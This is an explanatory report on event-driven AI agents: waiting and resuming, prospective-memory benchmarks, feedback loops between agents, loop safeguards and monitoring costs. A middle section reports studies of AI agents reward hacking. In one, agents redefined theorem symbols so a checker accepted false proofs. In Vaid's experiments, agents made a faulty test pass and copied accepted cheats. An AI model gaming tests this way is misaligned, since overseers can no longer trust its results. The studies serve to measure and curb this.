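Li and colleagues used a language model to write the chats, and they acknowledge that the messages are more repetitive than real ones. When they rewrote 50 test cases by hand, the tested model's output changed in six, but it changed in eight when they reran the originals, so the writing style seems to matter little. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and current models would probably do better.

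### Missed events leave no feedback

A pharmacy can improve its threshold by recording which briefings the pharmacist found useful. But as Tang and colleagues point out, this feedback covers only the occasions when the agent acted. If the agent ignores a notice, the pharmacist has no briefing to judge, so the records don't distinguish a missed recall from a notice that didn't matter.

If the software learns only from complaints about needless briefings, it will keep raising the threshold, and nobody will notice the recalls it misses. To prevent this, someone could read a random sample of the ignored notices each month. If the agent ignored 1,000 notices and two in a sample of 100 deserved a response, it probably missed about 20 in total, though the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 5 or 60.

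## Waiting, remembering and resuming

Once the agent has started, it may have to wait again before it can finish. Suppose it briefs the pharmacist about notice 118 and finds that the wholesaler has no replacement antibiotic. The pharmacist tells it to draft an order for 50 vials as soon as the wholesaler's website shows enough stock, which could take ten minutes or three days. The agent has to notice the change and still have the instruction and a record of what it has already done.

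### Why agents wait badly

An agent's run continues only as long as the model keeps making tool calls, which leaves no natural place for waiting. A model with nothing useful to do tends to call another tool or finish. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, from October 2025, describes agents that give up after a few checks and others that check so often that they fill their *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once.

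Frequent checking is expensive because each result stays in the agent's history, and the model reads the whole history again at the next check. If a check uses c tokens by itself (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text) and each check adds h tokens to the history, then n checks use:

total tokens = nc + hn(n + 1)/2

For a long wait the second term dominates, and doubling the wait nearly quadruples the cost. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, measured this in a simulation in which a small model waited for a remote job to finish:

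| Mean tokens per task | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every 15 minutes and keeps its history | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Model checks every 15 minutes and sees only the current status | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Ordinary program watches the job and calls the model at the end | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |

With c at about 124 and h at about 30, the formula reproduces the 12-hour and 24-hour figures in the first row almost exactly.

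The ordinary program also beat the product Hunt and colleagues were describing, which comes from their own company, Corvic AI. That product uses a second model to match finished jobs with the agents waiting for them, and it used about 920 tokens however long the wait was. But an ordinary program would struggle to judge whether "limited availability, orders reviewed daily" on the wholesaler's page means the hospital can have 50 vials.

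Some agent software lets the model choose when to wake and gives it advice on timing. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description of one wake-up tool, which includes instructions for the model to consider what it is waiting for before choosing how long to sleep. For a software test that takes about eight minutes, the advice is to sleep twice, for about 270 seconds each time, instead of waking every minute.

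### SentinelStep

Microsoft Research moved the waiting into the software around the model. SentinelStep, part of a prototype agent called Magentic-UI, is a monitoring step that specifies the actions that collect the information, the condition that ends the wait, and the polling interval. For the pharmacy, the action would be to open the wholesaler's page for the antibiotic, the condition would be at least 50 vials in stock, and the interval might be 30 minutes. Magentic-UI proposes all three, and the user can change them before the run starts. The first interval is a guess based on the task, since email needs more frequent checks than quarterly earnings. The software adjusts the interval later.

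SentinelStep saves the agent's state after the first check and restores it for each later one, so the history stops growing. The saved state includes what the first check found, so the agent can recognise changes since then. Each time the state is restored, the agent would no longer remember what it learned or did in later checks unless the software had stored that elsewhere.

Microsoft tested SentinelStep on an early set of 28 simulated scenarios. It made little difference to tasks that lasted a minute or less. It raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks, though the agent still failed most of them. These percentages match one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the test may have been very small, and the difference between the one-hour and two-hour scores with SentinelStep is probably due to chance.

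### SentinelBench

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), released that June, is a much larger test. It has 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, including an email service, a calendar, a stock-trading site and a music service. Each application replays a scripted series of events while the agent uses it through a browser, so every agent faces the same events. A task lasts up to ten minutes by default. When the agent concludes it has finished, it notifies the user by filling in a contact form.

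In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch for a change and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. In another 42, it also has to do something, such as open each chat to look for a new file or "like" a new song whose lyrics mention a subway. About half of these 80 tasks have a relative condition, such as a software project gaining 200 more stars, so the agent has to remember the starting value.

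In the remaining 20 tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could pass every watching task by reporting success just before the deadline.

### The wait_for tool

Maldaner and colleagues gave each agent one of two tools for waiting. The `sleep` tool pauses for a number of seconds that the model chooses. The model then gets a new screenshot and decides what to do next. The `wait_for` tool takes a condition in plain English and a time limit, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds, and works as follows:

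1. It saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Every second, it captures the text again and compares it with the baseline, ignoring any changed passage that the model has already examined.
3. When it finds a new difference, it asks the model whether the change meets the condition. If the answer is yes, the wait ends and the agent continues.
4. If the answer is no, the tool lets at least 20 seconds pass before it asks again, then 40, and then 60 each time after that.
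5. It reloads the page after three minutes, after another six, and then every eight, in case the page doesn't update by itself.
6. At the time limit, it reloads the page once more and asks the model about all the differences from the baseline.

Comparing text every second uses no tokens, so watching a quiet page uses almost none. Because of the pauses, the model may not examine an event on a busy page for a minute, and an event on a page that needs reloading may go unseen for eight minutes.

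### Results with GPT-5.4

Maldaner and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the ten-minute tasks, and then on the same tasks with events replayed at a quarter of the speed, so that each could last 40 minutes:

| GPT-5.4 | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, `wait_for` | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| 10 minutes, `sleep` | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| 40 minutes, `wait_for` | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |
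| 40 minutes, `sleep` | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |

Agents with `sleep` typically paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or didn't pause at all. On the ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls with `sleep` and 6 with `wait_for`. The most expensive 40-minute task cost $31.15 with `sleep`.

The frequent checks probably explain why `sleep` gave faster reactions. But the reaction times cover only the tasks the agent completed. The agent with `sleep` stopped before the event happened in most of its failures on the 40-minute tasks. In one task where nothing happens, GPT-5.4 filled in the contact form to report that it had found no message mentioning the user.

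`wait_for` scored higher overall, but `sleep` did better on tasks that needed action. On the ten-minute tasks, `wait_for` passed 35 of the 38 watching tasks and 19 of the 20 where nothing happens, compared with 29 and 14 for `sleep`. On the 42 that needed action, `sleep` passed 60% and `wait_for` 50%. That difference is only four tasks and could be chance. A plausible explanation is that `wait_for` watches the text of a single page, which a file inside an unopened chat may not change, whereas after a `sleep` the model can open each chat to check. Calling `wait_for` with a short time limit would give the model the same opportunity, though at a higher cost.

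Two weaker models, GPT-4o and the small Qwen 3.5 9B, passed between 46% and 49% of tasks with either tool, but `sleep` cost about twice as much as the other tool for both models.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model that Maldaner and colleagues tested, and there seem to be no published SentinelBench results for its successors. Newer models would probably give up less often, but if an agent checks every few seconds, each check would still add to the cost.

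The timing of events in SentinelBench is artificial. The condition an agent is waiting for becomes true at a random moment, whereas a real wholesaler might update its stock every morning, and a good agent would learn to check then. Most conditions also stay true once they are met, so a slow agent can still pass, but at a real wholesaler 50 vials might sell out within the hour.

For events that need a quicker response, the model could keep reading new information while it reasons. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested this on computer logs that arrived in pieces, each covering up to a second. With both models tested, agents that read and reasoned at the same time found problems significantly faster than agents that alternated between the two, and their accuracy was comparable.

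### What a resumed run needs

Suppose the antibiotic comes back into stock on the third day, after the hospital's computer has restarted. The new run has only what the software saved:

| What to save | In the pharmacy | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original purpose | Replace the recalled antibiotic: 50 vials, draft only | The agent drafts the wrong order, or sends it |
| The baseline | No stock on Monday | The agent can't recognise a change |
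| Work already done | Briefing sent, no order drafted | The pharmacist gets a second briefing |
| When the instruction lapses | After one draft, on Friday, or if the regulator withdraws the notice | The agent orders a drug that nobody needs |

The simplest way to let an agent resume work is to save its whole history, but the model then has to reread it all. Hunt and colleagues tested whether a short note could replace the history. In their simulation, an agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time and learned partway through that it had to keep using a certain setting. It then started a long job and stopped. When it resumed, it had to give the job's number, the number of tables moved so far, the next table and the setting.

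With 200 tables, the agent answered everything correctly in all 20 runs with its full history and in all 20 with a note based on a checklist of the four facts. The note reduced the resuming prompt from 8,308 tokens to 639. When the agent chose what to put in the note, it succeeded in only one of 20 runs. In 17 of the 19 failures, the only thing missing was the number of tables moved.

The checklist named exactly the facts needed for the test, which is harder to do in real work. Writing the note also used tokens. For a single resumption, the total was 10,978 tokens with the checklist and 9,401 with the full history, so a note saves tokens only if the agent resumes several times. Still, the pharmacy's software should require an entry in the note for each row of the table above, rather than let the model decide what to include. The software can fill in some entries itself, for instance by checking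 the ordering system for an existing draft.

### Acting at the right moment

A model can have an instruction in its context and still fail to act on it in time. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment *prospective memory*. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in conversations. In one example, a user mentions having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello without being asked.

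When Zhang and colleagues asked directly about such facts, leading models answered correctly about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Unprompted reminders became less reliable as conversations grew. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave 95% of the needed reminders in short conversations and 85% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. It also gave many unneeded reminders. In short conversations where the user had already dealt with the matter, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time. GPT-4o stayed silent 83% of the time but gave only 43% of the needed reminders.

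Searching a store of past messages didn't help. GPT-4.1 scored 60% overall when it had the whole short conversation and 52% when software retrieved the messages most similar to the latest one. A search for text similar to "I've arrived" can easily miss a sentence about a cello, because the two have almost nothing in common. A memory system that kept important facts permanently in the model's instructions scored 62%. The pharmacy should therefore include its standing instructions in every run instead of relying on the agent to look them up.

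In *PM-Bench*, the agent has a simulated week of 80 steps to carry out 81 tasks, each at a set time or after a certain event. Some messages cancel or reschedule earlier tasks. Average F1 across eight models was 60.0% with no special help and 65.1% when the model could choose whether to turn on a heartbeat. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with the optional heartbeat. An automatic heartbeat every 30 minutes lowered the average to 57.8% and produced 489 false alarms, compared with 178 for the optional heartbeat. A running list of pending tasks produced the fewest false alarms, 134, with an average F1 of 62.8%.

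No set-up completed more than half of the tasks that carried over from an earlier day, or more than half of those that a later message had changed. The models did worst when the cue appeared only in a source they had to check, such as an inbox. The pharmacy's agent has the same problem whenever it has to remember to look at the wholesaler's page, which is a good reason to have ordinary software check the page instead.

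### A list of pending intentions

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the running list, called PRO-MEMORY. Each entry records a goal, any condition the user gave for acting on it, whether the goal applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. The entry leaves the action open, so the agent can choose one that suits the circumstances when the time comes.

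When a new event arrives, the model selects up to eight entries that the event might affect and rereads the messages linked to them. For each entry, it decides whether to act, look for a missing fact, or wait. It can also conclude that the user has already achieved the goal or withdrawn it. After the agent acts on a one-time goal, the software removes the entry so that the goal can't trigger the action again. Repeating goals stay on the list.

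One test case for PRO-MEMORY and two other memory systems involved a scheduled call to an insurance desk. The other two systems found related messages and proposed the call too early. PRO-MEMORY waited, removed its entry for the call when a cancellation arrived, and did not propose the call at the original time. One of the other systems later proposed the cancelled call again.

Bei and colleagues tested PRO-MEMORY on PM-Bench and on the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, in which agents offer unrequested help to people working at a computer:

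| F1 | No memory system | Best other memory system | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| PM-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| PM-Bench, GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Unrequested help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.2% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Unrequested help, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.0% | 38.2% | 66.3% |
| Unrequested help, GPT-4o | 55.8% | 74.9% | 75.4% |

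PRO-MEMORY came first in all six comparisons, but in five of them it used an optional feature that turned the benchmark scorer's feedback after each simulated day or activity session into advice for later ones. A deployed agent would have this advantage only if someone regularly marked its mistakes. In the one comparison without the feature, GPT-4o on PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY led the best alternative by only one percentage point.

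Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On PM-Bench, replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's F1 by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. Discarding the pending list at every new event lowered F1 by only about two points, perhaps because the model could still find most of the tasks in its history. Leaving finished one-time goals on the list increased false alarms with both Claude models.

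PRO-MEMORY removes a one-time goal once the agent has acted, whether or not the action worked. If the pharmacy's agent submits a draft order and the ordering system rejects it, the goal has already been removed. The pharmacy would do better to remove the goal only after the ordering system confirms the draft exists.

### Learning from habits

Some useful actions don't follow from any instruction. If the pharmacist always checks the refrigerated stock after a delivery, the agent could prepare the list beforehand. *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, from October 2026, presents ProactMem, a memory system designed to learn such habits. It keeps up to 100 events from the last 72 hours in full. At the end of each day, a model summarises what happened and cites the original events, and software rejects any summary whose facts don't match them. After seven daily records, a model proposes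 habits, each with a trigger, an expected behaviour and a time window.

The software then replays the earlier records to test each proposal:

confidence = days when the behaviour followed the trigger / all observed days with the trigger

lift = confidence / share of all observed days with the behaviour

If deliveries arrived on eight days and the pharmacist checked the refrigerated stock afterwards on six of them, the confidence is 75%. If she checks the stock on half of all days, the lift is 1.5. ProactMem accepts a habit with at least three supporting days, a confidence of at least 50% and a lift of at least 1. The lift requirement is lenient, because a lift of 1 means the behaviour is no more common after the trigger than on other days. After accepting a habit, ProactMem lowers its priority after two misses in a row and suspends it after four.

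The researchers tested ProactMem on 4,539 events from four software projects, nine people's activity records and sensors in four homes. Annotators had marked 729 events as moments to offer help. ProactMem's F1 was 52.6%, compared with about 43% for the best of five alternatives. It found most of the opportunities in all three areas, but only 36% to 49% of its offers matched a marked moment. Some of the unmatched offers may have been useful but late, since annotators marked only the first suitable moment for each opportunity.

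F1 fell by four to seven points, depending on the area, when the habits were not tested against past records. A stronger model helped more. The main results used GPT-5.6 Luna, and replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol raised F1 from 49% to 59% for personal activity, from 59% to 69% for homes and from 55% to 66% for software projects.

The same researchers developed ProactMem and the benchmark together, so the method may perform better on this test than on other data. When a separate team labelled a sample of the events, ProactMem's F1 on that sample was similar for personal activity but lower for homes and software projects.

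## When agents trigger other agents

When the pharmacy's agent responds to notice 118, it may change something that other agents watch. Suppose the pharmacist approves the order for 50 vials, and the wholesaler's stock page drops from 120 vials to 70. Agents at other hospitals monitor that page, and some have instructions to order early when stock falls below 100. Their orders lower the stock further. A trade newsletter's agent detects the drop and publishes a warning of a possible shortage, and the pharmacy's monitor finds the warning an hour later. If the pharmacy's agent treats the warning as a new event and drafts a larger order, the chain becomes a loop that nobody designed, even though every agent followed its instructions.

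When one agent assigns a task to another, as in A2A, it chooses which agent will do the task, can check the task's status and receives a result. Unlike assigning a task, triggering another agent can take only sending a message, saving a file, publishing a page or changing a price. The triggering agent's software often has no record of which agents are watching, so it can't tell them to stop.

### How many runs one event can start

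Let m be the average number of further runs that each run triggers. An outside event starts one run, which triggers m more on average, each of which triggers another m, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

One event therefore produces 5 runs on average when m is 0.8, and 20 when m is 0.95. Small changes in m have a large effect near 1, since cutting m from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the total. When m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

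Some chains die out even when the average is above 1. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of triggering two more and a 40% chance of triggering none, so m is 1.2. A chain dies out if its first run triggers nothing, or if both of the chains it starts die out. The probability q of dying out satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q², which gives q = 2/3. A developer who tried the system three times would have about a 30% chance of seeing all three chains stop by themselves, and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

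### Why testing one agent can't reveal m

The average number of new runs that each report triggers, m, depends on who reads the report and how they react. Suppose every agent in a group sends its reports to eight others, and each recipient starts a run for one report in ten. Then m is 0.8. If the group grows so that each report reaches ten agents, m rises to 1, although no individual agent has changed. On a developer's test machine, where nobody reads the reports, m is zero.

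Testing each connection separately can be misleading. If each run of agent A triggers two runs of agent B on average, and each run of B triggers 0.6 runs of A, every round trip multiplies the number of runs by 1.2, even though B looks harmless when tested alone.

Inspecting the code has the same limitation, because a loop between two organisations' agents may not be visible in either one's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an automated scan for endless loops within individual agent projects. The scan covered 6,549 projects and flagged 74 possible loops, of which reviewers confirmed 68, in 47 projects. One was a program that retried a failed step without limit.

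Estimating m is easier once the agents are running together. If outside events started 40 of the 200 runs in a typical week, each event led to five runs on average, so m is 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. But the software must record what caused each run, which is difficult when a chain passes through other organisations.

### Loops between agents in 2026

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a loop that began by accident, when two agents kept answering each other until their owner took one down. The researchers then made four deliberate attempts to cause a loop on the chat service Discord. In one exchange, someone who didn't own the agents asked one of them to contact the other and compare notes on recent projects. The agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, which would hardly show on a bill. Not every attempt produced a loop, but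 all of them used a disproportionate amount of computing for the task.

If every message gets exactly one reply, m is 1, and the conversation continues until something outside it stops it. The software around the agents can make replies more likely. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of how ideas spread between agents, each message arrived with an automatic reminder of which tool to use to reply. Agents often exchanged four or more messages, but the experimenters gave each agent only ten turns, so no conversation could go on for days.

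In early 2026, the Hacker News post *It looks like the status/need-triage label was removed*, by nickswalker, linked to an issue page for Google's Gemini CLI coding agent where automated messages about a label seemed to be looping. One reader commented that an early step in writing any reply bot is to stop it from replying to itself. That safeguard wouldn't stop a loop between two bots, because each would be replying to the other.

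A post can get many replies without starting a chain. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, *When Agents Talk* (2026) found 17 posts about agents working overnight, with an average of 3,444 comments each. Some agents may have commented because another agent's comment triggered them, but others may have been visiting on a schedule and answering the original post, so the comment counts alone aren't enough to calculate m.

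Agents can also pick up bad work from shared files. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproved statement became trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. Other agents found these false proofs while browsing the library for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

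It's hard to measure how much agents influence each other in incidents like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through a message board, but adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### An experiment on cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it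 made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models reviewed them without knowing which condition each agent was in.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code from the previous round and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

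In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting bad work seems to offer limited protection if other agents can still read it.

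Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one of six teammates' submissions was an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

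The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, leaving 191 live agents. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

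The planted cheater can't account for all of this. In the first of those rounds, at most six agents, or about 3% of the live agents, could have seen its code. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty, which suggests a second cause. The problem also made a large difference, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one.

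Vaid's agents worked in fixed rounds, regardless of what their teammates had done. No agent's output started another agent, so the results can't be used to estimate m. They do show that agents can pass on a bad method. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each response run with a short note instead of the full history may therefore reduce this carry-over, at least for coding tasks like these.

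### Safeguards from older automation

Email had reply loops long before language models. If two people on holiday both have automatic replies turned on, each reply can set off another. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) sets out rules to prevent this. It also describes a worse failure, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message causes several more, so m is above 1.

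Moore recommended that every automatic reply include the header field `Auto-Submitted` with the value `auto-replied`. Scheduled messages use `auto-generated` instead. Programs shouldn't send an automatic response to a message with either value. The field marks a message as automatic but doesn't record how many programs have already reacted.

Several other rules help when a program leaves out the mark. By default, an absence notice should go to the same sender at most once every seven days, so even two faulty responders would exchange few messages. Each reply should go to only one recipient so that replies don't multiply. A responder can also leave the technical return address empty, so that other automatic responders have nowhere to reply.

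These rules limit replies but not other actions. The pharmacy's agent could read an automatic delivery notice and update its stock records without breaking the rules. If the updated records then triggered another agent, neither that agent nor any later one would receive the email's mark.

GitHub has a similar problem with *workflows*, automated steps that can run when something changes in a software project. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that changes made with a workflow's built-in credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, generally don't start new workflows. For example, if a workflow uses it to label an issue, another workflow that normally runs when someone adds a label won't start. The credential acts as the mark because it shows that a workflow made the change.

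An exception is that a workflow can always start another with an explicit command, so it can assign work even though GitHub blocks most accidental triggers. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, any resulting runs wait for a person to approve them. A developer can bypass these limits by giving the workflow a personal access token, which makes its changes count as ordinary events. An agent that acts through a person's account would probably bypass them in the same way.

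GitHub also limits chains in which one workflow's run triggers the next. According to its *Events that trigger workflows*, such a chain can go only three levels past the first workflow. If A is set to start B, B to start C, and so on up to F, then E and F don't run.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets a higher limit. Its Lambda service runs a customer's code when an event occurs, and a mistake can make that code create the same kind of event again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, supported services attach a counter to each event, and Amazon's programming library passes along the updated count when the code sends the event on. Lambda stops the next run after the same code has run about 16 times in one chain.

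This works only if every part of the loop passes on the counter. Lambda can't currently detect a loop that goes through AWS's DynamoDB database, for instance. The email alert can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, although a usage metric records the stopped run immediately. In August, AWS (2026) extended loop detection to all its commercial regions. Customers who want a loop can turn detection off.

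Both counters limit how long a chain can get, but not how many branches it has. If every branch carries its own count, the expected number of runs from one event is:

| Further runs per run (m) | No limit on length | First run plus three levels | 16 runs in each chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 15 | 65,535 |

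A limit of 16 steps works well for a simple loop but poorly for one in which the number of runs doubles at each step. The software also needs a limit on the total number of runs that one original event can lead to.

### How paraphrasing removes the marks

AWS can keep count because its software copies the counter from each incoming event to the outgoing one. A language model reads an event's content and writes a new message, which has no counter unless the program around the model copies it over.

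In the antibiotic shortage example, notice 118 leads to an order, then a lower stock figure, then a newsletter article. The article has a different source, identifier and wording from the notice, so the pharmacy's duplicate checks wouldn't connect them. Asking the model to repeat a mark in its text would be unreliable, because the next model may leave it out of a summary.

Ordinary software should therefore keep the record. For each run, it can save the original event and chain length of everything the agent reads. It can attach those events to everything the agent sends or publishes, along with a chain length one higher than the largest it saved. This would work within one hospital, and between organisations that agree on a format. But a stock figure or a price usually has no place for such a record, so chains that pass through them need a safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

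### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Trading programs react to prices and volumes that other trading programs have changed. On 6 May 2010, these reactions contributed to a sudden crash in US markets, though prices recovered most of their losses within minutes. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

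At 2:32 p.m., a large investor's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. Other programs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market. By 2:45 the investor's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

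The high volume came largely from programs passing the same contracts around, although high volume usually means there are many buyers. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. The pause stopped all the programs and gave buyers time to return, so the exchange didn't need to work out which program had triggered which.

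The pause covered only the futures market, and many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, some for as little as a cent. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. The staff's account of the causes is also incomplete. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

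The pharmacy could use a similar pause. If more than ten response runs about one medicine started within an hour, the software could hold further events until the pharmacist reviewed them. It should still let notices from the regulator through, because otherwise a loop about stock levels could delay a recall.

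## Allocating computing power to continuous monitoring

A monitor uses computing power at every check, whether or not anything has changed, and it may run for years. The pharmacy, which monitors a single page, could use almost any design. A hospital group with 1,000 monitors has to decide how much of the checking a language model should do, and what can wait when there isn't enough computing power for everything.

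### What a day of monitoring costs

The daily cost has two parts, one for looking and one for responding:

daily cost = monitors × checks per day × cost per check + response runs per day × cost per run

Suppose 1,000 monitors each check one page hourly, for a total of 24,000 checks a day. If a language model reads the page every time at $0.01 a check, the same price as a run of Parallel's base monitor, the checks cost $240 a day. Another 20 response runs a day at $2 each would add $40.

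Now suppose ordinary software first compares each page with its stored copy, and only 2% of checks find a difference. The model then reads 480 pages a day, for $4.80. If each comparison costs $0.0001, the 24,000 comparisons add $2.40.

| Daily cost of 1,000 monitors | Comparisons | Model checks | Response runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, model reads every page | $0 | $240 | $40 | $280 |
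| Hourly, comparison first | $2.40 | $4.80 | $40 | $47.20 |
| Every 5 minutes, model reads every page | $0 | $2,880 | $40 | $2,920 |
| Every 5 minutes, comparison first | $28.80 | $4.80 | $40 | $73.60 |

When a comparison step filters out unchanged pages, the computing power the model uses depends on how often the pages change. Checking twelve times as often mostly finds the same changes sooner, so the model has little extra to read. For the same reason, the `wait_for` tool in SentinelBench used much less computing power than repeated sleeping.

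Response runs now make up 85% of the hourly cost. If half of them are false alarms, preventing those would save $20 a day, more than all the checks cost. The formula also leaves out people's time. If a pharmacist costs the hospital $60 an hour, two minutes spent reading a briefing cost as much as the run that produced it.

### The price of screening

A first stage that uses little computing power can discard events that matter. Suppose that, of the events that deserve a response, the comparison catches only 90% because it ignores small changes, and the model would recognise 95% if it received them all. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Independence matters less here than for false alarms from satellites, because the combined figure must lie between 85% and 90% however the mistakes overlap.

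If 20 events a day deserve a response, the model alone would miss one and the two stages together would miss 2.9. In the hourly example, the comparison saves about $233 a day but causes 1.9 more misses, so it saves roughly $120 per extra miss. That saving is worth the extra misses for trade news but far too small to justify them for drug recalls.

A looser comparison may be much better value. Suppose it passed 10% of checks to the model and caught 99% of the events. The model checks would cost $24 a day instead of $4.80, but the system would miss only 1.2 events. Each additional event caught would cost about $11. A comparison that discards only identical text should miss almost no events, so most of the risk comes from extra rules such as keyword lists and minimum sizes of change.

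The hospital group can also single out the 20 most important pages and have the model read them at every hourly check, which would cost only $4.80 a day.

### One watch for many subscribers

A shared monitor would eliminate most requests to the regulator's server and also save the hospitals money. If 1,000 hospitals each used a model to check the notices every hour, they would spend a total of $240 a day, compared with 24 cents a day for one shared monitor. Running the shared monitor every minute would cost $14.40 a day and cut the average wait for detection from 30 minutes to 30 seconds.

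The hospitals don't all need the same alerts, because they stock different medicines. The shared service can read each notice once for all of them and record the medicine, its ingredients and the batch numbers in separate fields. Each hospital's own software can then look those up in its stock list. This takes almost no computing power, and the hospital doesn't have to send its list to anyone.

When the service has more pages than it can check often, it should give more checks to those with more subscribers. Under the square-root rule, a page with 100 times as many subscribers as an otherwise similar one should get ten times as many checks.

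Sharing a monitor also makes its failures more serious. If 1,000 hospitals each run a separate monitor that independently misses 5% of notices, about 950 of them still learn of any given recall. A single shared monitor with the same miss rate alerts all of the hospitals to 95% of recalls and none of them to the other 5%. The average number of hospitals alerted is the same, but when the shared monitor misses a recall, no hospital can warn another. Some of the money saved by sharing should therefore pay for a second monitor that works differently, perhaps by reading manufacturers' letters instead of the regulator's page.

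### When one event wakes every agent

Sharing the monitoring doesn't reduce the work that follows. If notice 118 starts an agent at all 1,000 hospitals, the agents all need a language model in the same few minutes. Even if every hospital has one six-minute response run a day, an average of only about four runs are active at a time. A provider with capacity for 1,000 runs at once could start them all immediately, but its machines would be idle more than 99% of the time.

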